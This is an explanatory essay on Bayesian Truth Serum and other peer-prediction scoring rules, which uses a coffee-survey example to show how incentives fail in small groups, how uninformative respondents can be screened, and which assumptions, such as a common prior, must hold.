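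With many respondents, more scoring rules are possible because one person's score can also depend on the others' probabilities. Cvitanić and colleagues construct a score for three types of respondent that adds fourth-degree terms to the logarithm and still makes honesty strictly best. To exclude such scores, they add a condition called separation of variables. Roughly, the gap between two respondents' scores may depend jointly on their own two probabilities, but this joint effect must not depend on the probabilities other respondents gave. The logarithm is then the only possibility, given some smoothness and symmetry requirements, at least three possible states and an infinite population. If the scores must also sum to zero, they equal the BTS scores up to a scale factor.

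Even without separation of variables, any such score must rank respondents by the probability they gave to the true state. Suppose there are two states, and Ann thinks the first is more likely than Bob does. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the amounts by which Ann's report outscores Bob's in each state. Ann must expect to score higher with her own report than with Bob's, so the average of *D*₁ and *D*₂, weighted by her probabilities, must be positive. Bob must likewise expect to score higher with his own report, so the average weighted by his probabilities must be negative. The two averages differ only in that Ann's puts more weight on *D*₁, so *D*₁ must be positive and *D*₂ negative, which means Ann scores higher if the first state is true and Bob scores higher if the second is.

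Posterior locality is useful for identifying experts, but it isn't always appropriate. Cvitanić and colleagues think it suits election polls and market research, where the goal is to learn the distribution of answers. It suits a survey of economists about inflation less well, since an economist who predicts her colleagues' answers well may be no better at predicting inflation. If the aim is only to encourage honesty, many other scores are available.

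In *Bayesian Truth Serum and Information Theory*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues derive the logarithm without considering incentives. They pair every respondent with every other and transfer points within each pair according to the actual share of the opponent's answer (*a*) and the respondent's forecast of that share (*f*). They require that no points change hands when *a* and *f* are equal. Their most demanding axiom is that when both *a* and *f* are products, the points for the products must be the sum of the points for the factors. The only continuous functions that satisfy both requirements are multiples of ln(*a* / *f*), and adding up the transfers across pairs gives the BTS formula for groups of any size.

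### What survives in a finite group

The incentive proof, by contrast, relies on the group being very large. Mytsyk and colleagues separate the parts that hold exactly for every group size from those that hold only as the group size approaches infinity.

The honest forecast is exactly optimal in any group of two or more if the weight α is 1 and the others are honest. A respondent's own answer counts towards the actual shares, so the prediction score alone would reward her for raising her forecast for that answer. In a group of ten, a customer who says "yes" would do best on that score by forecasting 70% instead of the honest 67%. But her forecast also counts towards the geometric mean, so lowering her forecast for her own answer raises her information score. At α = 1 the two effects cancel out. At α = 0.5 her best forecast in the same group is 62.5%, and at α = 2 it is about 68.4%. If α is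 no greater than one divided by the group size, there is no best forecast, because she can always gain by forecasting a still lower share for her own answer.

When α = 1 and everyone answers honestly, each respondent's expected total is exactly zero before she learns her signal, because the scores sum to zero and all respondents have the same expected total at that point.

That lying earns less than honesty is only a limiting result. For any given prior it holds once the group is large enough, but it can fail in a small one. In the coffee survey, with honest forecasts and α = 1, a customer who likes the coffee would gain or lose the following by saying so:

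| Customers in the group | Expected total for "yes" minus expected total for "no" |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −0.01 |
| 6 | +0.04 |
| 10 | +0.16 |
| Very large | +0.33 |

In a group of three, she does better to lie. Her own answer is a third of the total, so saying "no" guarantees "no" a share of at least 33%, which is already as much as she forecast. Her own vote adds more to the share of the answer she expects to be rarer.

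This example contradicts Weaver and Prelec's claim, made in a footnote, that honesty is optimal in expectation "even for very small N". Mytsyk and colleagues cite another counterexample with three respondents, found by Witkowski and Parkes in 2012. Cvitanić and colleagues also prove that, with a finite number of respondents, no score with posterior locality can both sum to zero and make honesty strictly best for every prior.

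Six customers are enough in the coffee example, but the required number depends on the prior, which the survey's owner doesn't know. Mytsyk and colleagues trained their model on groups of 64 responses. They expected, but didn't guarantee, that the limiting result would hold approximately at that size, because random variation in the shares shrinks with the square root of the group's size.

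## Finding the respondents whose answers carry no information

A respondent with no information about a question gives the highest-scoring answer only by luck. Over enough questions, her total score should therefore fall below those of honest, informed respondents. The coffee survey shows how far it falls and how many questions a researcher needs to see the difference.

### What guessing costs

Suppose a few customers fill in the survey without tasting the coffee, too few to affect the shares or the average forecasts. They still think a hit and a flop are equally likely, so their best forecast for "yes" is halfway between 80% and 40%, or 60%. This forecast gets a prediction score of −0.09 if the coffee is a hit and −0.08 if it is a flop.

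If she always answers "yes", her information score is +0.24 for a hit and −0.34 for a flop. Her totals are +0.15 and −0.42, which average −0.14. Always answering "no" averages −0.21, and clicking at random averages −0.17. Honest customers who have tasted the coffee average zero.

On a single question, luck easily hides a gap of 0.17. The standard deviation of the scores, the usual measure of their spread, is about 0.39 per question for honest customers and random clickers alike. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides it by the square root of *n*. A researcher who wants to flag only 5% of honest customers and miss only 5% of random clickers needs a cut-off 1.645 standard deviations from both averages:

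2 × 1.645 × 0.394 / √*n* = 0.173

This gives √*n* = 7.5, so the survey needs about 56 questions, with the cut-off at an average of about −0.09. With 20 questions, the rate of each kind of error would be about 16%.

Careless forecasts give respondents away much sooner, because the logarithm punishes extreme mistakes heavily:

| Respondent | Average total per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
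| Always "yes", forecasts 60% | −0.14 | 68 |
| Random answer, forecasts 60% | −0.17 | 56 |
| Random answer, random forecast from 0% to 100% | −0.50 | 14 |
| Always "yes", forecasts 99% | −1.31 | 5 |

The last respondent loses little when a coffee is a hit but scores −2.43 when it is a flop. With five questions and a cut-off of −0.4, he stays above it only if all five coffees are hits, and the chance of that is 3%. About 2% of honest customers would fall below the same cut-off.

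When uninformed respondents are rare, even a 5% error rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. If 20 of 400 customers click at random, the 56-question screen would catch 19 of them but also flag 19 of the 380 honest customers, so half of the people it flagged would be honest.

The figure of 56 is also optimistic, because it holds only if each question is about a different coffee with its own chance of being a hit. Ten questions about the taste, smell and price of one coffee would provide much less information than ten about different coffees. And if a fifth of respondents click at random, they pull the actual shares towards 50%. This shrinks the gap from 0.17 to 0.12 and raises the number of questions needed to about 71, assuming that the honest customers don't allow for the random clickers in their forecasts.

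Weaver and Prelec's survey was about the right length, with 60 items, 20 of them invented. They checked whether low scores identified individuals whose answers were uninformative, using the group that they paid by information score and gave no reason to exaggerate. Participants with higher total information scores tended to claim to recognise a smaller share of the invented items (a correlation of −0.60) and to be better at telling real items from invented ones (+0.69).

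Three participants stood out, with totals of 4.1, 5.2 and 6.9, while everyone else scored between 9.4 and 14.6. One of the three claimed to know *The Deli*, a film that never reached American cinemas, but not *The Big Lebowski*. Another claimed to know an obscure rum called Oronoco but not Jim Beam.

These are strong correlations for a formula that uses no information about which items are real. But the whole experiment had 117 participants in four groups, so the correlations probably rest on about 30 people. They are also partly automatic, because claiming to recognise an invented item usually scored badly and so lowered the total. Such a claim can also be an honest mistake rather than a lie or a careless click. Just over half of this group said they recognised "interjunction", an invented term that Weaver and Prelec think many people confused with "interjection".

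A score that gives people a reason to be honest isn't necessarily a good measure of how well they answered. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested this by simulating classes of 500 students who graded each other's work. Each student graded four submissions per assignment, over as many as 15 assignments. All the students reported honestly, but some were more accurate than others.

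Most of the peer prediction payments tested were poor at separating accurate graders from inaccurate ones. Measuring how far each student's grades were from the average grade for the same submission worked better. Real grades from four semesters of a computer science course at Northwestern University gave noisier results in the same direction.

None of these methods asked for forecasts, so the result doesn't apply directly to BTS. It does suggest that the simple distance measure is better suited to screening answers than to rewarding them. In the simulations, students could easily exploit the measure by moving their grades towards the expected average. A researcher who screens answers after the survey, without tying any reward to the screen, has less reason to worry about that.

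### Screening by the forecasts alone

In the coffee survey, almost all of the gap in total scores comes from the answers rather than the forecasts. Honest customers who have tasted the coffee have an average prediction score of −0.072, and those who haven't tasted it but sensibly forecast 60% average −0.086.

Radas and Prelec nevertheless screen respondents by their forecasts. Their method needs only one question and a forecast of how others will answer it, because they assume that informed respondents know much more than the coffee customers do. In their model, a product is either good or bad. "Credible" respondents can tell which it is, and they also know how many people of each kind will say they would buy it. The others can't judge the product, so they forecast an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is.

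Suppose that 60% of respondents are credible. Of these, 70% would buy a good product and 20% a bad one. Among the remaining respondents, 45% say they would buy in either case, and good and bad products are equally likely. The share of "yes" answers is then:

- Good product: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 60%
- Bad product: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 30%

Credible respondents, whether or not they would buy, forecast 60% or 30%, whichever is right, and get a perfect prediction score of zero. Everyone else forecasts 45% and scores about −0.05 whether the right figure is 60% or 30%. The researcher keeps only the respondents with the highest prediction scores and gets a corrected estimate of 70% for the good product and 20% for the bad one.

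The proof that the best forecasters are the credible respondents takes one line, because the model assumes that credible respondents forecast perfectly. Radas and Prelec extend the proof to longer lists of answers and to more than two levels of quality, but the extension relies on the same assumption.

Real forecasts don't fall neatly into two values. A credible respondent who overshoots and forecasts 75% for the good product scores as badly as someone who knows nothing, and an ignorant respondent who happens to guess 60% gets a perfect score. The practical version of the method therefore works with probabilities:

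1. Compute everyone's prediction score for the question.
2. Fit two overlapping distributions to the scores, one for a high-scoring group and one for a low-scoring group. This gives each respondent a probability of belonging to the high-scoring group.
3. Add up these probabilities for the respondents who said they would buy, and divide by the total for all respondents.

For example, suppose two respondents say they would buy, and their answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being informative. Two others say they would not, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The corrected estimate of the share who would buy is 1.0 / 2.5, or 40%, instead of 50%.

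Radas and Prelec tested the method in three online experiments with new gadgets, many of them from crowdfunding sites, such as a Bluetooth tracker and a device that turns a phone into a hologram projector. In the first experiment, one group said whether they would buy each product at three different prices. Another group could enter a lottery for the same product, on the understanding that the winner would buy it. In the other two experiments, people said whether they would buy a product and could buy it later in the survey. The errors in this table are the average differences between the estimated and actual shares, in percentage points. The errors for the corrected estimates are ranges because Radas and Prelec tried three kinds of distribution in the second step.

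| Experiment | People | Said they would buy | Actually did | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 5–82% | 6–71% (entered the lottery) | 12 | 11–12 |
| 2 | 200 | 22–58% | 1–11% | 34 | 21–26 |
| 3 | 500 | 34–60% | 2–9% | 40 | 31–33 |

The improvement was not statistically significant in the first experiment, but it was significant across the other two for all three kinds of distribution. The corrected estimates were still several times higher than actual sales. In the third experiment, for example, 44% of one group said they would buy a metal USB drive and 2% bought it. The corrected estimates were between 28% and 34%.

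It isn't clear that the method succeeded by finding credible people. Purchases in the last two experiments were so far below intentions that almost any method of lowering the estimates would have reduced the errors. Some of the shortfall also had nothing to do with whether people understood the product. About 20 people in each group of the third experiment said that having to give an address or write a cheque had put them off. The correction still helped after Radas and Prelec raised the sales figures to allow for this, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence that the people they identified as credible were better informed or more attentive.

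The first experiment is a harder test because the actual shares were closer to the stated ones. With the normal distribution, one of the three used, the correction lowered the estimate in all 16 cases where fewer than half of respondents said they would buy. Where more than 60% said so, it raised the estimate in four of seven cases and increased the error in all four. The correction therefore tended to exaggerate whatever the majority said. This should happen if credible respondents hold clearer views than the rest, as in the model, but also if the method discards honest people who disagree with the majority.

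### Knowing people and knowing the matter

One objection to the method is that a respondent can accurately forecast other people's answers without knowing the subject himself. A cashier who has never tasted the new coffee might notice that four customers in five come back for another cup. If he forecasts that 80% of respondents will say they like it, then picks his own answer at random, a screen based on forecasts will rate him as a perfect respondent.

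People can also know a subject well and still misjudge what others in their field think about it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked how likely it is that digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience, will exist by 2040. It also asked participants to guess the median answer in their own group of experts. Specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but the median was 50%. These are group figures, so they don't show whether the best-informed specialists guessed worse than their colleagues.

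The objection is weaker when a method uses the answers as well as the forecasts. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) presents a model that estimates how likely each respondent is to receive the correct signal. McCoy and Prelec tested it on seven sets of questions with known answers, including whether particular cities are state capitals, what works of art cost and whether skin lesions are malignant. Across 220 respondents, the model's estimates of expertise correlated at 0.79 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.74 for an established model that used only the answers.

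Forecasts may therefore add a little to what the pattern of answers reveals, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forecasts. McCoy and Prelec tested that effect more directly. When they removed the forecasts from their own model, its conclusions about the questions became almost the same as those of a majority vote. Forecasts also have to vary from question to question. They point out that forecasts don't help if everyone says 50% every time.

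Another way to use forecasts doesn't reward people for knowing what the crowd thinks. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, asked people how likely a statement was to be true and what average probability others would give. They treated a large gap between the two figures as a sign of expertise. In their model, the gap is proportional to how far a person's private signal has moved her from the common prior, so someone who has learned nothing has no gap. They used the gaps to give some people's estimates more weight, not to exclude anyone.

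The coffee customers could similarly estimate the chance that the coffee is a hit and predict the average of other customers' estimates. A customer who hasn't tasted it would say 50% and expect an average of 50%, leaving no gap. One who likes it would say 67% and expect 53%, a gap of 14 points. One who dislikes it would say 25% and expect 46%, a gap of 21 points. The gap distinguishes both informed customers from the uninformed one, and it is larger for the customer who dislikes the coffee, even if the coffee turns out to be a hit.

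This measure works only for people who answer sincerely. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by 33 points on average, so someone who types them could look like more of an expert than a sincere respondent. Martinie and colleagues removed some careless answers by excluding those in which the stated probability contradicted the person's own choice of "true" or "false". The method also needs a factual question, because it makes little sense to ask people for the probability that they themselves like a coffee.

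Asking people how much they know is simpler, but it may not work. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports a study in which 32 participants, about a tenth of the sample, described themselves as extremely knowledgeable. Combining their judgments gave worse predictions than combining everyone's.

### What screening does to honest minorities

Prelec's theorem protects people in the minority only on average over the possible states. A researcher who screens respondents has scores only from the state that occurred, and in that state honest people in the minority can score poorly. For example, the 20 honest customers who disliked a hit each scored −0.78.

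Screening by forecasts also works against the honest minority. When the coffee is a hit, their honest forecast of 50% has a prediction score of −0.19, while a customer who never tasted it and forecast 60% scores higher, at −0.09. A researcher who removed the worst forecasters would remove the honest minority first and keep the people who knew nothing. If she kept only the best forecasters, she would conclude that everyone liked a hit, when 20% did not, and that nobody liked a flop, when 40% did.

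Radas and Prelec rule this out in their model by assuming that credible people forecast equally well whichever answer they give. That may be reasonable when experts can recognise a good product they don't want themselves, but it is much less reasonable when a person's own taste is her main evidence about everyone else's, as in the coffee survey.

More questions help only people who are sometimes in the majority. If a customer's tastes vary from one coffee to the next, her good and bad luck will average out. But suppose a customer dislikes every new coffee she tries, always says so, and always forecasts 50%. She scores −0.78 for each hit and +0.32 for each flop, an average of −0.23, while a random clicker averages −0.17. The 56-question screen would therefore be more likely to flag her than the clicker, even though she answered truthfully every time.

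This is because BTS rewards information about the state of the world, which here means how popular the coffee is. Her taste never changes, so her answer doesn't show whether a particular coffee is popular. But it does show what she likes, which is what a survey of customers' tastes is supposed to find out, so removing her would make the results less accurate.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the survey. When the question has a correct answer, responses unrelated to it are of little use, however sincere the respondent is. In a survey of tastes or opinions, deleting the low scorers can remove a real group of people and make the majority look larger than it is. It is safer to treat a low total as a reason to check a respondent's other answers, as Weaver and Prelec did with their three low scorers, and to report the results both with and without the excluded respondents.

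### Repeated questions and attention checks

Researchers can also look for uninformative answers without asking for forecasts, for example by asking the same questions twice. Suppose attentive customers repeat their earlier answer 95% of the time and random clickers repeat theirs half the time. With eight repeated yes/no questions, flagging everyone who contradicts themselves at least twice would catch about 96% of the clickers and wrongly flag about 6% of the attentive customers. This is roughly as accurate as 56 questions scored with BTS, and it doesn't penalise anyone for an unusual opinion.

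In practice, attentive people may not be so consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined people's existing ratings of AI systems' responses or of requests made to such systems. Developers use ratings like these to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study did not include forecasts, so it cannot show how well BTS would have worked on the same raters.

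One of the datasets, PRISM, contained 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person on a 100-point scale. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One person had rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

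The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference. In another 14, they thought people had formed an opinion on the spot and could reasonably have formed a different one the next time. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and that reply could seem either balanced or evasive. The distinction matters for screening because the second kind of answer still carries some information, but it depends on the researchers' own reading of each case.

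In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters also rated harm 13 points higher on average. This shows that screening can change the results a great deal, but not that it makes them more accurate. Someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, and such raters could account for part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve the models trained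 on the ratings.

Consistency checks also miss people who are consistently uninformative. A customer who always clicks "yes" will give the same answers every time. The woman who booked a hotel room for her father will too, if she sincerely guesses that he slept well each time the hotel asks. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters may understand a word such as "helpful" differently, yet each may apply their own meaning consistently.

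*Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* (Kopitar and Stiglic, 2023) reviews many other checks that survey researchers use for carelessness. Some look for long runs of the same answer or very short response times. Others compare a person's answers to questions that most people answer alike. These checks take respondents little or no extra time, but researchers disagree about which ones work. One study that Kopitar and Stiglic cite recommends flagging anyone who gives more than seven identical answers in a row, while another found that such runs had no significant relation to carelessness.

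Even a combination of signs may not identify careless respondents very accurately. Kopitar and Stiglic reanalysed a survey of 605 people in which the researchers had told 244 participants to answer quickly and carelessly. The original study's best model, which used both answers and response times, had an accuracy of 66% when averaged across the careful and careless groups, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding standard measures of carelessness made no noticeable difference. People who are told to be careless may behave differently from those who are bored, so accuracy in an ordinary survey could be higher or lower.

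The simple checks and the BTS scores miss different people, so it is useful to combine them. Repeated questions quickly catch people who click at random. Reversing the wording of some questions separates the customer who dislikes every new coffee from the one who always clicks "no", because only the first will switch to "yes" when the form asks whether she prefers the old coffee. Someone who guesses sincerely passes both tests, but if the questions have correct answers and there are enough of them, her BTS total can still show that her answers don't follow the facts.

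## What must be true of the respondents, and how to check it

The customer who dislikes every new coffee weakens the incentive for honesty as well as the screening, because she can expect to earn more by lying. Prelec's proof assumes there are no respondents like her. It also assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, that a person's own answer affects her forecast, that each person's taste is independent evidence, that the group is large, and that nobody cares about anything except the score. Real surveys violate most of these assumptions to some degree. Respondents can still have a reason to be honest if the violation is small, because honest answers earn strictly more than lies in the model, but a large violation can reverse the incentive.

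### People who know that their taste is unusual

Impersonal updating means respondents with the same signal make the same forecast. In the coffee survey, everyone who dislikes the coffee should forecast 50% "yes". Suppose one customer finds dark roasts too bitter, knows few people agree with her, and has read the roaster's tasting results. Her honest answer is "no", but she forecasts 80% "yes" because she is sure the coffee is a hit. The other customers answer and forecast as before.

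| Her answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (honest) | ln(0.2 / 0.361) = −0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |
| "Yes" (a lie) | ln(0.8 / 0.629) = +0.24 | 0 | +0.24 |

Her forecast is exactly right, so her prediction score is zero whichever answer she gives. At $1.50 per point, answering honestly costs her about $1.25, and she knows this before she answers.

Being in the minority does not cause her problem. Someone who dislikes the coffee and has no other information thinks it has only a 25% chance of being a hit, so he expects "no" to be more common than the others forecast, whereas she expects it to be less common.

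Lying can raise her expected score even if she isn't certain of a hit. In this example, it does so for anyone who dislikes the coffee but gives a hit more than about a 45% chance, which means forecasting that more than 58% of answers will be "yes". That includes the customer who dislikes everything new, because her dislike is no evidence about whether the coffee will be a hit, and she should still give a hit a 50% chance. Her expected score is then −0.05 for "yes" and −0.12 for "no".

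Ordinary conversation can have the same effect. If a customer who dislikes the coffee hears that one friend likes it, her chance of a hit rises from 25% to 40%, but honesty is still her best choice. If she hears that a second friend likes it too, the chance rises to 57%, and she does better to lie. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on eliciting predictions, points out that earlier peer-prediction research implicitly assumed that everyone has the same amount of information. That assumption is least plausible when only some respondents have studied the subject.

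Sometimes adding another answer solves the problem. Suppose one customer in ten dislikes every new coffee, everyone knows this proportion, and the form offers "No, I rarely like new coffees" as a third option. That answer will be exactly as common as everyone forecasts, so it scores zero whether the coffee is a hit or a flop. Such a customer would expect −0.05 for "yes" and −0.13 for a plain "no", so the truth is again her best answer. Prelec's model requires a separate answer for each signal, and disliking this coffee is a different signal from disliking all new coffees. The drawback is that everyone has to forecast a longer list of answers.

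### Groups that start from different beliefs

The common prior is a belief that all respondents supposedly share before they consult their own taste. Weaver and Prelec doubt that people really hold such a belief.

Suppose half the canteen's customers work in an office and half in a warehouse, and both groups have the same tastes. Before tasting a dish, the office workers think it has a 90% chance of being a hit, while the warehouse workers think it has a 10% chance. If this is because they have different priors, each group will think the other is wrong rather than adjust its estimate on learning the other's, as it would if they only had different information.

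The table shows the information scores that each customer expects if everyone else is honest and she knows how the others forecast.

| Customer | Chance given to a hit | Forecast of "yes" | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, likes the coffee | 95% | 78% | +0.27 | −0.52 |
| Office, dislikes it | 75% | 70% | +0.14 | −0.32 |
| Warehouse, likes it | 18% | 47% | −0.23 | +0.26 |
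| Warehouse, dislikes it | 4% | 41% | −0.32 | +0.40 |

Everyone in the office does best by answering "yes" and everyone in the warehouse by answering "no", whatever they think of the coffee. Everyone answering honestly is therefore no longer an equilibrium. If people followed these incentives, their answers would reveal which building they worked in but nothing about their taste.

Scoring each building separately solves the problem, because people within a building do share a prior. An office worker who dislikes the coffee then expects to score +0.08 for answering "no" and −0.11 for "yes". The form has to ask respondents to forecast answers in their own building, and each building needs enough respondents. The survey's owner also has to know which respondents share a prior, which is easy when they are divided by building and much harder when they are divided by, say, political outlook.

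### When a person's own answer changes no forecast

Stochastic relevance, the condition that different signals lead to different forecasts, fails when the distribution of answers is public knowledge. Suppose the canteen polled all its customers last week and put up a poster saying that 70% prefer the new coffee. Everyone now forecasts 70%, whatever their own taste. If they all answer honestly, the information score is ln(0.7 / 0.7) = 0 for "yes" and ln(0.3 / 0.3) = 0 for "no".

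A customer loses nothing by lying here, so honesty is still an equilibrium but not a strict one. The slightest embarrassment or effort could lead her to give another answer. In a small group, the effect of her own vote would even favour the rarer answer.

Zhang and Chen (2014) prove in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* that without stochastic relevance, no method can give people a strict incentive to reveal their signals, even if the survey's owner knows the prior. If two signals lead a respondent to the same beliefs about everyone else, any given report has the same expected payment after either signal, so the best report after one is also the best after the other.

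With three or more answers, the condition can fail for some of them even when nobody knows the distribution. Suppose customers choose between "I like it", "too bitter" and "too weak". If the coffee is a hit, 80% will like it, 12% will find it too bitter and 8% will find it too weak. If it is a flop, the shares will be 40%, 36% and 24%. Either complaint lowers a customer's estimate of the chance of a hit to 25%, so a customer loses nothing by giving one complaint in place of the other.

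Such exact coincidences are rare. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues) shows that if signals are independent given the state, stochastic relevance always holds when the state varies continuously. With a fixed list of possible states, it holds except in special cases like this one. But a near coincidence, as with the coffee that either 62% or 58% of customers would prefer, still gives people little reason to be honest.

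### Shared causes, small groups and outside stakes

The proof also assumes that signals are independent given the state. If a customer already knows whether the coffee is a hit, learning one person's taste should not help her predict another's. Suppose a faulty machine burns the coffee of a few customers, who realise what has happened. They can't treat their dislike as evidence about the coffee, so they are in the same position as the customer who dislikes everything, and "yes" is their best answer. The fault would not cause this problem if nobody could tell whose coffee was burnt, because everyone's taste would be equally good evidence.

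The guarantee also needs a large group. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example where it fails with three raters. The product they rate has a 70% chance of being good. A good product satisfies 80% of people and a bad one 10%. A satisfied rater expects a total score of −0.450 if she is honest and +0.298 if she claims to be dissatisfied. In a very large group with the same beliefs, she would do better to be honest.

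Finally, respondents must have no stake in the result. Prelec explicitly assumes that they want only to maximise their scores. This is reasonable for the ESP Game, whose players, as Waggoner and Chen note, needn't care whether the pictures end up with good labels. But a policy adviser with political beliefs, in Lehmann's example, may slant her advice to influence the decision. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, mention a diner who hides her good opinion of a restaurant because she doesn't want it to become crowded.

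At $1.50 per point, a customer who dislikes the coffee loses only about 46 cents on average by lying. If she values pleasing the cook at a dollar, the canteen would have to pay about $3.30 per point to make honesty the better choice.

Weaver and Prelec gave some participants a known stake in their answers by paying them 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, on top of the payments for their scores. Someone who claimed every item would have made an average of 8 cents per item, while the participants made 35 cents. In most surveys, the owner doesn't know what a particular result is worth to the people answering.

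### Checks on the data

The simplest check is to compare the average forecasts of people who gave different answers. In the coffee survey, people who answered "yes" forecast a "yes" share 17 points higher than people who answered "no" did. Real forecasts are noisier. If they have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the averages of 80 "yes" respondents and 20 "no" respondents has a standard error of 5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be clear, but a gap of 5 could easily be chance.

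If there is no gap, either the question lacks stochastic relevance or the answers carry little information, and the owner can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

But a gap doesn't prove that everyone does best by answering honestly. If the office and warehouse workers all answered honestly, those who said yes would forecast 63% "yes" on average, and those who said no would forecast 56%. The survey would pass the check even though half of its respondents would have done better by lying.

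It therefore helps to look at how much predictions vary among people who gave the same answer. Under impersonal updating they wouldn't vary at all, but Weaver and Prelec report that they vary considerably. Some of this variation is harmless, because a respondent may type a rough or rounded version of a belief that would still make honesty her best choice.

For a yes/no question, you can roughly count the respondents who have reason to doubt that honesty benefits them. They are the ones who forecast a smaller share for their own answer than the group's average forecast. Nobody does this in the original coffee survey. In the two-building case, if the coffee is a hit, the average forecast is 61% "yes". The 40% of all customers who work in the warehouse and like the coffee forecast a lower share of "yes". The 10% who work in the office and dislike it forecast a higher share of "yes", and so a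 lower share of "no" than average. These two groups make up half of all customers, and they are exactly the ones who would gain by lying.

Careless forecasts inflate the count because every odd forecast is counted as a real belief. The count is also reliable only if the answers are honest. If the people at risk have already switched their answers to match their forecasts, the count will not show a problem.

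The owner can detect this by taking people who gave the same answer and comparing their average forecasts by age, workplace or experience with the product. If people who answered "yes" forecast 78% on average in the office and 47% in the warehouse, they don't share a prior, or at least don't have the same information. If almost everyone in one building answers "yes" and almost everyone in the other answers "no", the cause may be a real difference in taste or the incentive to lie. Talking to a few respondents may be a better way to find out which it is than collecting more statistics.

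The most direct check is to include items whose true answers the owner knows, such as Weaver and Prelec's invented names and terms. Their first experiment had 24 of these. The table shows the average information scores for each answer, grouped by what participants earned.

| Payment | Claimed to recognise an invented item | Did not claim to |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive tied to answers | −0.70 | +0.21 |
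| Bonus for high information scores | −0.99 | +0.34 |
| The same bonus, plus ten cents per claimed item | −0.93 | +0.27 |
| Ten cents per claimed item only | +0.23 | +0.08 |

False claims scored worse than honest answers on 21 of the 24 items with the bonus for high scores, and on 22 with both the bonus and the ten-cent payments.

In the group that had only the ten-cent payments, false claims scored better than the truth. Participants exaggerated more than they expected each other to, so claims were more common than predicted. Weaver and Prelec aren't sure why, but they suggest that people may have persuaded themselves that they weren't exaggerating and so underestimated how much others would. The formula can therefore reward lies if more people lie than respondents predict, so an owner should run this check under the same incentives as the real survey.

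For real items in the same experiment, however, "recognise" scored +0.16 and "do not recognise" +0.08 in the group with only the bonus, so someone who honestly didn't know a real item would have scored slightly higher by claiming to recognise it. Weaver and Prelec reply, in discussing their second experiment, that this person couldn't have known the item was real. An unfamiliar name was likely to be an invented one, and claiming to recognise an invented name would have lowered their score by far more than claiming a real one would have raised it.

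Testing respondents on known items can't confirm that they meet the requirements for every other question in a survey. People may have similar beliefs about how many others recognise a brand, but very different beliefs about how many share their politics.

### Assumptions that other methods can drop

Stochastic relevance is necessary, but Zhang and Chen show that some of the other conditions are not. If the owner knows the prior, stochastic relevance alone is enough for a version of Miller and colleagues' peer-prediction method that scores each report against all the others. Signals don't have to be independent given the state, and different respondents can have different kinds of signal.

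If the owner doesn't know the prior, Zhang and Chen use two rounds and at least three respondents. Everyone first reports a signal. Each person then sees one other person's report and forecasts the reports of all the rest. The person whose report was shown earns more if it led to a better forecast.

This requires a slightly stronger condition, which Zhang and Chen call second-order stochastic relevance. Roughly, someone who already knows his own signal must change his forecast when he learns another person's. The coffee survey meets this condition, because a customer who dislikes the coffee forecasts 50% "yes" before seeing anyone else's answer, 56% after seeing one "yes" and 44% after seeing one "no". The method still assumes that respondents share a prior, and Zhang and Chen leave the case where they don't to future research.

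Cvitanić and colleagues take another approach, choice-matching, in which a respondent receives her own prediction score plus the average prediction score of the people who gave the same answer. She normally expects people who share her view to forecast most as she does, so she expects to score highest by giving the same answer as them. According to the abstract of a 2017 talk at the Tinbergen Institute, honesty is the best strategy if people with the same true answer have sufficiently similar beliefs, so their forecasts no longer have to be identical.

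But the beliefs of the customer who is sure that 80% will like the coffee are still too different from the other respondents' for honesty to be her best strategy. She expects people who answer yes to score −0.04 on average and people who answer no to score −0.19, so she expects to gain 0.15 by falsely answering yes. That is much less than the 0.83 she expects to gain by lying under BTS.

### Asking before and after

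If people have different private priors, you can't tell what someone experienced from a forecast they make afterwards. Witkowski and Parkes illustrate this with a buyer who thinks there is a 34% chance that another buyer will like the same camera. She may have started at 59% and been disappointed, or started at 14% and been pleasantly surprised.

They solve this by asking the buyer for the forecast twice, once before the camera arrives and once after she has used it. The shop infers a good experience if her forecast rises and a bad one if it falls. It then scores both forecasts against the experience it infers for another buyer.

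The paper uses the quadratic rule, which gives 2*y* − *y*² points if the other buyer was happy and 1 − *y*² if not, where *y* is the forecast. A buyer whose forecast fell from 59% to 34% scores about 1.40 points across the two forecasts if the other buyer was happy and 1.54 if not. The paper prints 1.54 for the case where the other buyer was happy, which appears to be a mistake.

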